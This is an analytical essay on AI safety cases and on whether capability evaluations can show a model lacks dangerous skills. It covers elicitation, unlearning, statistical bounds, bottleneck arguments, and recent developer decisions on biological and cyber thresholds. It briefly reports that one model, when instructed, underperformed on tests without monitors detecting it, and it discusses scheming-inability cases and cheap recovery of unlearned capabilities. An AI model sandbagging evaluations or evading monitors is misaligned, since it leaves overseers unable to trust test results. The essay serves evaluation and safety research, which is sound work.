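Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can't establish upper limits on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators have elicited everything the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an old model that initially exploited 5% of one type of software flaw on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With new scaffolding, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. They add that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so even one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while attempting the task. They think more thorough testing can't overcome this problem as long as evaluators judge capabilities only by observed behaviour.

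Barnett and Thiergart concede, however, that evaluators can assess what a human attacker could do without finding everything the model is capable of, as long as they are better than the attacker at eliciting dangerous capabilities. They consider this possible in principle, though not with the evaluations of 2024. It requires that attackers lack some of the evaluators' tools or access, and if the weights are public, both have essentially the same access.

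Clymer and colleagues address uncertainty about elicitation with a margin of safety. The developer shows that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, so moderately better prompting or scaffolding wouldn't make it dangerous. They give GPT-2, from 2019, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues similarly propose setting the maximum allowed score low enough that an unexpected improvement in performance wouldn't immediately create a dangerous capability.

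A margin works well against small improvements, but scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold. After unlearning, a score can be an especially misleading measure of the margin. Diamant and colleagues' prefix raised one SimNPO model's biology score from 26% to 60%, so the low score had made the margin look wide when a single piece of text could bring the knowledge back. For an unlearned model, it makes more sense to measure the margin by how much stronger or more expensive an attack would have to be to restore the capability.

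Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests that fail to elicit a capability can't show that nobody ever will. A safety case can make a narrower claim, for instance that a particular kind of attacker with a particular kind of access won't elicit it within three months. People are confident that GPT-2 is harmless not only because of its test scores but also because they know how small it is and roughly what it learned from. A developer can similarly combine failed tests with evidence about how it removed the capability.

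### Eight arguments for coverage

Each argument below could support the claim that a test suite would have found the capability if it had survived, but each depends on a premise that the test results alone can't establish.

| Argument | Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed a large number of probes | The probes differ in the ways that matter | The probes repeat a few ideas, or all use one format |
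| The suite has a high diversity score | The score measures differences that affect elicitation | A capability appears in a region that the varied probes never reached |
| The suite filled every cell of a grid | The grid includes every relevant kind of attack, and each cell received enough competent attempts | A technique outside the grid works, or further attempts in a tested cell succeed |
| The success rate is below a statistical bound | Users' requests resemble the generator's | Users search for the requests that work best |
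| The model fails at the bottlenecks, and outside experts agree on what these are | Every route to the harm passes through a bottleneck | Someone finds a route around them |
| The model fails even under attacks stronger than the actor's | The stronger attack would work whenever one of the actor's would | The actor succeeds with a method that the stronger attack doesn't subsume |
| Relearning costs about as much as teaching a reference model | The evaluators attacked both models equally well | Someone finds a cheaper way to retrain the unlearned model |
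| The suite finds most planted capabilities | Natural capabilities are about as easy to find as planted ones | The suite misses knowledge in models whose unlearning is known to have failed |

The number of probes shouldn't count as a separate argument. It matters mainly for the statistical bound, and repeated probes add little even to that. External reviewers raised a similar objection to Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) judged the tests of the model's stealth to be less independent than one would expect from their number.

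Diversity scores are more useful for criticising a safety case than for supporting one, because a low score can reveal a gap in the tests' coverage, but tests that score highly can still miss things.

Other people can check a grid for gaps. A biologist can read a list of twenty categories and notice that diagnosing failed experiments isn't on it, but nobody can see what is missing from 100,000 probes by looking through them. A grid with the number of attempts in each cell can therefore support the claim that the listed techniques failed after a stated amount of effort, but not that every technique would fail.

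Of these arguments, only the statistical bound directly limits the success rate, but it is easy to misuse. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If a developer shows that users have at most a 5% chance of eliciting the capability during the period of use, this meets the target only if at most one in fifty successful elicitations leads to a catastrophe, which no test of the model can show. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. A bound can still be useful for a small group of known users whose requests the developer can compare with the test.

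#### Bottlenecks

The bottleneck argument reduces how much the tests have to cover. Suppose an attacker must complete five steps to cause harm, and can't complete one of them without expert help. If the model can't provide that help, the attacker fails, even if the model is excellent at the other four. The developer can then concentrate on that step instead of testing all of biology.

This argument works only if attackers can't avoid the step. Google DeepMind's safety case relied on a similar premise, that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that involved no exceptional stealth and found two clear ones. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital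 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a model could cause such damage deliberately. But they show that one change can cause enormous damage under ordinary oversight without anyone having to hide it, which gave the reviewers good reason to doubt that stealth is a bottleneck.

Outside experts should agree on the bottlenecks before they see the model's results. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks that the model performs badly on. They also point out that some attack methods may be secret for national security reasons, so independent academics might not know about them. The developer may therefore need a government agency to review the list of bottlenecks.

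#### Stronger attacks

For users who can only send prompts, attacks that change the model's weights are often the best available evidence of what they could elicit. These attacks put Barnett and Thiergart's condition into practice, because the evaluators have access that the attacker lacks. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning almost always recovered at least as much of the capability as the best prompt attack. But fine-tuning rarely failed, so there is little evidence about how well prompts work when it does.

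Clymer and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations of the task, as the standard for inability arguments. They say it could miss an ability if the model solves the task differently from the demonstrations, if the training fails for technical reasons, or if the data is too limited. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training on purpose. Goemans and colleagues add that some governments may have better private data than the evaluators, and could use it to train a more capable version of the model.

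Evaluators can address some of these problems by using several kinds of fine-tuning and confirming that each works on a model with a known hidden capability. They can't do much about an attacker with better data, except leave a wider margin.

#### Relearning cost and detection rate

If an unlearned model needs about as much training to regain the capability as a reference model needs to learn it, that is the strongest evidence that the capability is no longer in the weights. This evidence also applies to prompts that nobody has tried, since a prompt can't recover knowledge that the model doesn't have. However, Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression can make a model harder to retrain even when the knowledge remains. An unlearned model could therefore need as much training as the reference model even though some knowledge survives, because the unlearning slows learning about as much as the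 surviving knowledge speeds it up. Evidence about the training data would help to rule this out.

The detection rate measures how good the test suite is, not what the target model can do, so it can't support a safety case alone. But a safety case that relies on negative test results needs a detection rate.

For a model available only through an API, the best combination is therefore a set of well-reviewed bottlenecks and attacks stronger than the users', with a detection rate showing that the tests work. For downloadable weights, the difficulty of relearning the capability matters most. The other arguments can help reviewers find weaknesses, but none of them would be enough for a safety case in either situation.

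### The same model behind an API and as a download

Suppose the developer with the unlearned biology model has these results, which are invented for illustration:

- Outside specialists have agreed on two bottleneck tasks that a person with basic training can neither do alone nor avoid.
- The model fails both tasks and easier versions of them, even with relevant papers in the prompt.
- An adaptive search for prompts finds nothing, and neither does fine-tuning on one million tokens of biology text.
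- Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens restores the original performance, at a computing cost of under $100. A reference model needs 21 million tokens.
- The suite finds 45 of 50 planted capabilities.

#### Access through an API

The developer plans to offer the model first to 50 vetted laboratories for three months, without selling fine-tuning. The results support a claim such as "a customer with basic training who can only send prompts is unlikely to get useful help with either bottleneck task during this period." The claim has a safety margin because the fine-tuning attack failed, and that attack is stronger than anything these customers can do through the API.

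A statistical bound can add something about ordinary use. If each laboratory makes 20 relevant requests, there will be 1,000 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that these have at most a 5% chance of including a success, the developer needs about 58,000 independent probes, all negative. This assumes a perfect judge and users who write requests in the same proportions as the generator. If the judge recognises only 80% of successes and users are up to twice as likely as the generator to write any given request, the number rises to

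58,000 × 2 / 0.8 = 145,000

The generator can easily write this many probes, but making them independent is much harder. If the results of probes that share an idea have a correlation of 0.1, each idea counts as at most ten independent probes, however many variations the generator writes. The developer would then need more than 14,500 different ideas. Two narrow tasks may not offer that many, so the developer might have to accept a looser bound or admit fewer users.

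Model-written tests have a large role here. A generator can write the probes for the statistical bound, an attacker model can search for prompts that elicit the capability, and the developer can rerun the suite whenever the model changes. People still have to identify the bottlenecks and check whether the generated tasks represent them. The claim also depends on secure weights and proper customer vetting, which the tests don't cover.

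#### Downloadable weights

If the developer publishes the same weights, the inability argument fails. Anyone with the right 20 million tokens and $100 can restore the capability, as the developer's own experiment shows. Fine-tuning on one million tokens is no longer a stronger attack than the actor could carry out. A bound based on 1,000 expected requests is also irrelevant, because people can sample the model as often as they like.

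The evidence supports the much narrower claim that this model gives someone who retrains it little or no advantage over a comparable model that never learned the material. That claim could matter if equally capable models without the material are already public. If they aren't, the release may still be dangerous, because an attacker gets a capable model and can easily teach it the material.

The data might still be an obstacle if the 20 million tokens include unpublished measurements that only a few laboratories have. The developer would then have to show that the data is hard to get and that no public substitute works.

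Model-written tests can still measure performance as retraining proceeds, and a single success after a cheap attack would be enough to reject the release. But most of the safety case now rests on the reference model, the search for cheaper attacks and the availability of the data, and more negative probes would not change the $100 figure.

### Margins and conditions for testing again

A safety case should state how wide its margins are. In the API example, the margin is the difference between the strongest attack that failed and what a customer could do. For downloadable weights, it is the difference between the cost of restoring the capability and the attacker's budget. An attacker with $10,000 could run the invented attack a hundred times. If recovery cost $100,000, the margin would be only tenfold, and it might disappear if someone found a cheaper method.

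The right size for a margin depends on how quickly attacks improve and how quickly the developer can respond. If the safety case fails, the developer can take down a model served through an API but can't recall downloaded copies of an open model. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a case for an open model may need more foresight and a more comprehensive analysis of threats. They recommend written procedures for revising the case and withdrawing the model in an emergency, but warn that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

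Barrett and colleagues say that a case should state how long it stays valid and which observations would invalidate it. For the biology model, the conditions for re-testing could include:

- anyone eliciting the capability, which refutes the claim immediately;
- further training of the model, including more unlearning;
- new tools, longer prompts, a fine-tuning service or access for a new group of customers;
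- a new elicitation method that raises scores on similar models;
- new publications or data that let people avoid a bottleneck or retrain the model more easily;
- the end of the stated period.

If the weights leak, the developer should immediately assess the model as a downloadable one. A safety case for a model offered through an API should include that assessment from the start, so that the developer already knows how serious a leak would be.

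### What developers now claim

A careful safety case can still give only weak support for a claim about real use. In Barrett and colleagues' review, six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published case. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks Google designed, but weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on its situational awareness.

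The reviewers also couldn't tell exactly what the case covered. It didn't define severe harm or specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across a company with about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research. The reviewers had little contact with Google, so internal documents may contain answers to some of these questions. They praised the case as unusually explicit and could criticise it in such detail only because Google had published it.

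One of their objections was that the case relied too heavily on testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, make the same criticism of AI safety cases in general. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as those for bird strikes are only one part of the evidence. AI developers too often argue that a model is safe because they tested it at the end and found nothing wrong.

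This criticism is especially relevant to removed capabilities. A developer who filtered the training data can show what it removed, how often the filter made mistakes and how it chose the categories. These records support the claim that a capability is gone in a way that more probes can't. Testing is still necessary, because engineers understand how an engine's design affects its performance far better than anyone understands how training data produces a model's skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong hacking results show that careful filtering can leave most of a capability in place.

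#### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic's recent system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and ruled out CB-2, while acknowledging some uncertainty.

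Automated tests contributed to the CB-1 decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic applies stronger safeguards when it can't confidently rule the capability out, so it didn't need to prove that the model was dangerous.

The CB-2 decision depended much more on human judgment. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also lists weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment among the model's shortcomings. But in a separate exercise on protecting crops, graders couldn't reliably distinguish plans by teams that included specialists from plans by generalist teams when both had the model's help.

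Anthropic did much of this testing on an earlier version without the usual safeguards, and says some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. If so, the final model could be more capable than the experts' ratings suggest. Anthropic observed some of the same weaknesses in the final model, so this doesn't overturn its conclusion, but the premise about elicitation isn't fully supported.

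Anthropic again ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. According to the passages he quotes from the card, no report in one exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those written with Claude Opus 5.5. Unless the developer sets a threshold in advance, each modest improvement can look like another reason to keep the previous decision.

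*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Stating this claim openly is better than leaving it as a hidden assumption, because critics can then look for threats the company missed.

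#### OpenAI and cyberattacks

OpenAI went from being unable to rule out a capability to confirming it in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

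OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, without waiting for proof. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. This supports a policy of treating a capability as present when the evidence can't rule it out. If OpenAI had assumed Astra was safe until tests proved otherwise, it would have spent the weeks before that confirmation working on a dangerous model with weaker protections.

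The card also reports that when evaluators instructed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, which is a reason for caution about negative results. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but monitoring a model's written reasoning isn't enough to rule that out. OpenAI later revised the alignment section to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

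### Will inability arguments still work for more capable models?

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong today but expect them to become less useful as AI becomes more capable, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have at least some dangerous capabilities. They expect developers to rely increasingly on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on the advice of other AI systems.

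Recent system cards mostly support this prediction. In the card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For CB-1, Anthropic already relies on safeguards instead of inability. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument for Astra at its highest cyber threshold.

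The case for keeping inability arguments is that a developer can deliberately remove a capability rather than wait to see whether a model happens to lack it. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering viral proteins out of the training data had a greater effect in larger models, so the benefit doesn't necessarily shrink with size. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may need less scaffolding to show what they can do, which would make it more informative when a model fails a test, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

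The two positions partly concern different capabilities, since precise facts are easier to keep out of a model than skills that draw on general ability. In the biology example, a developer might be able to rely for years on the model not knowing some unpublished measurements. It would be much less safe to assume that the next model still couldn't use a user's laboratory notes to work out why an experiment failed.
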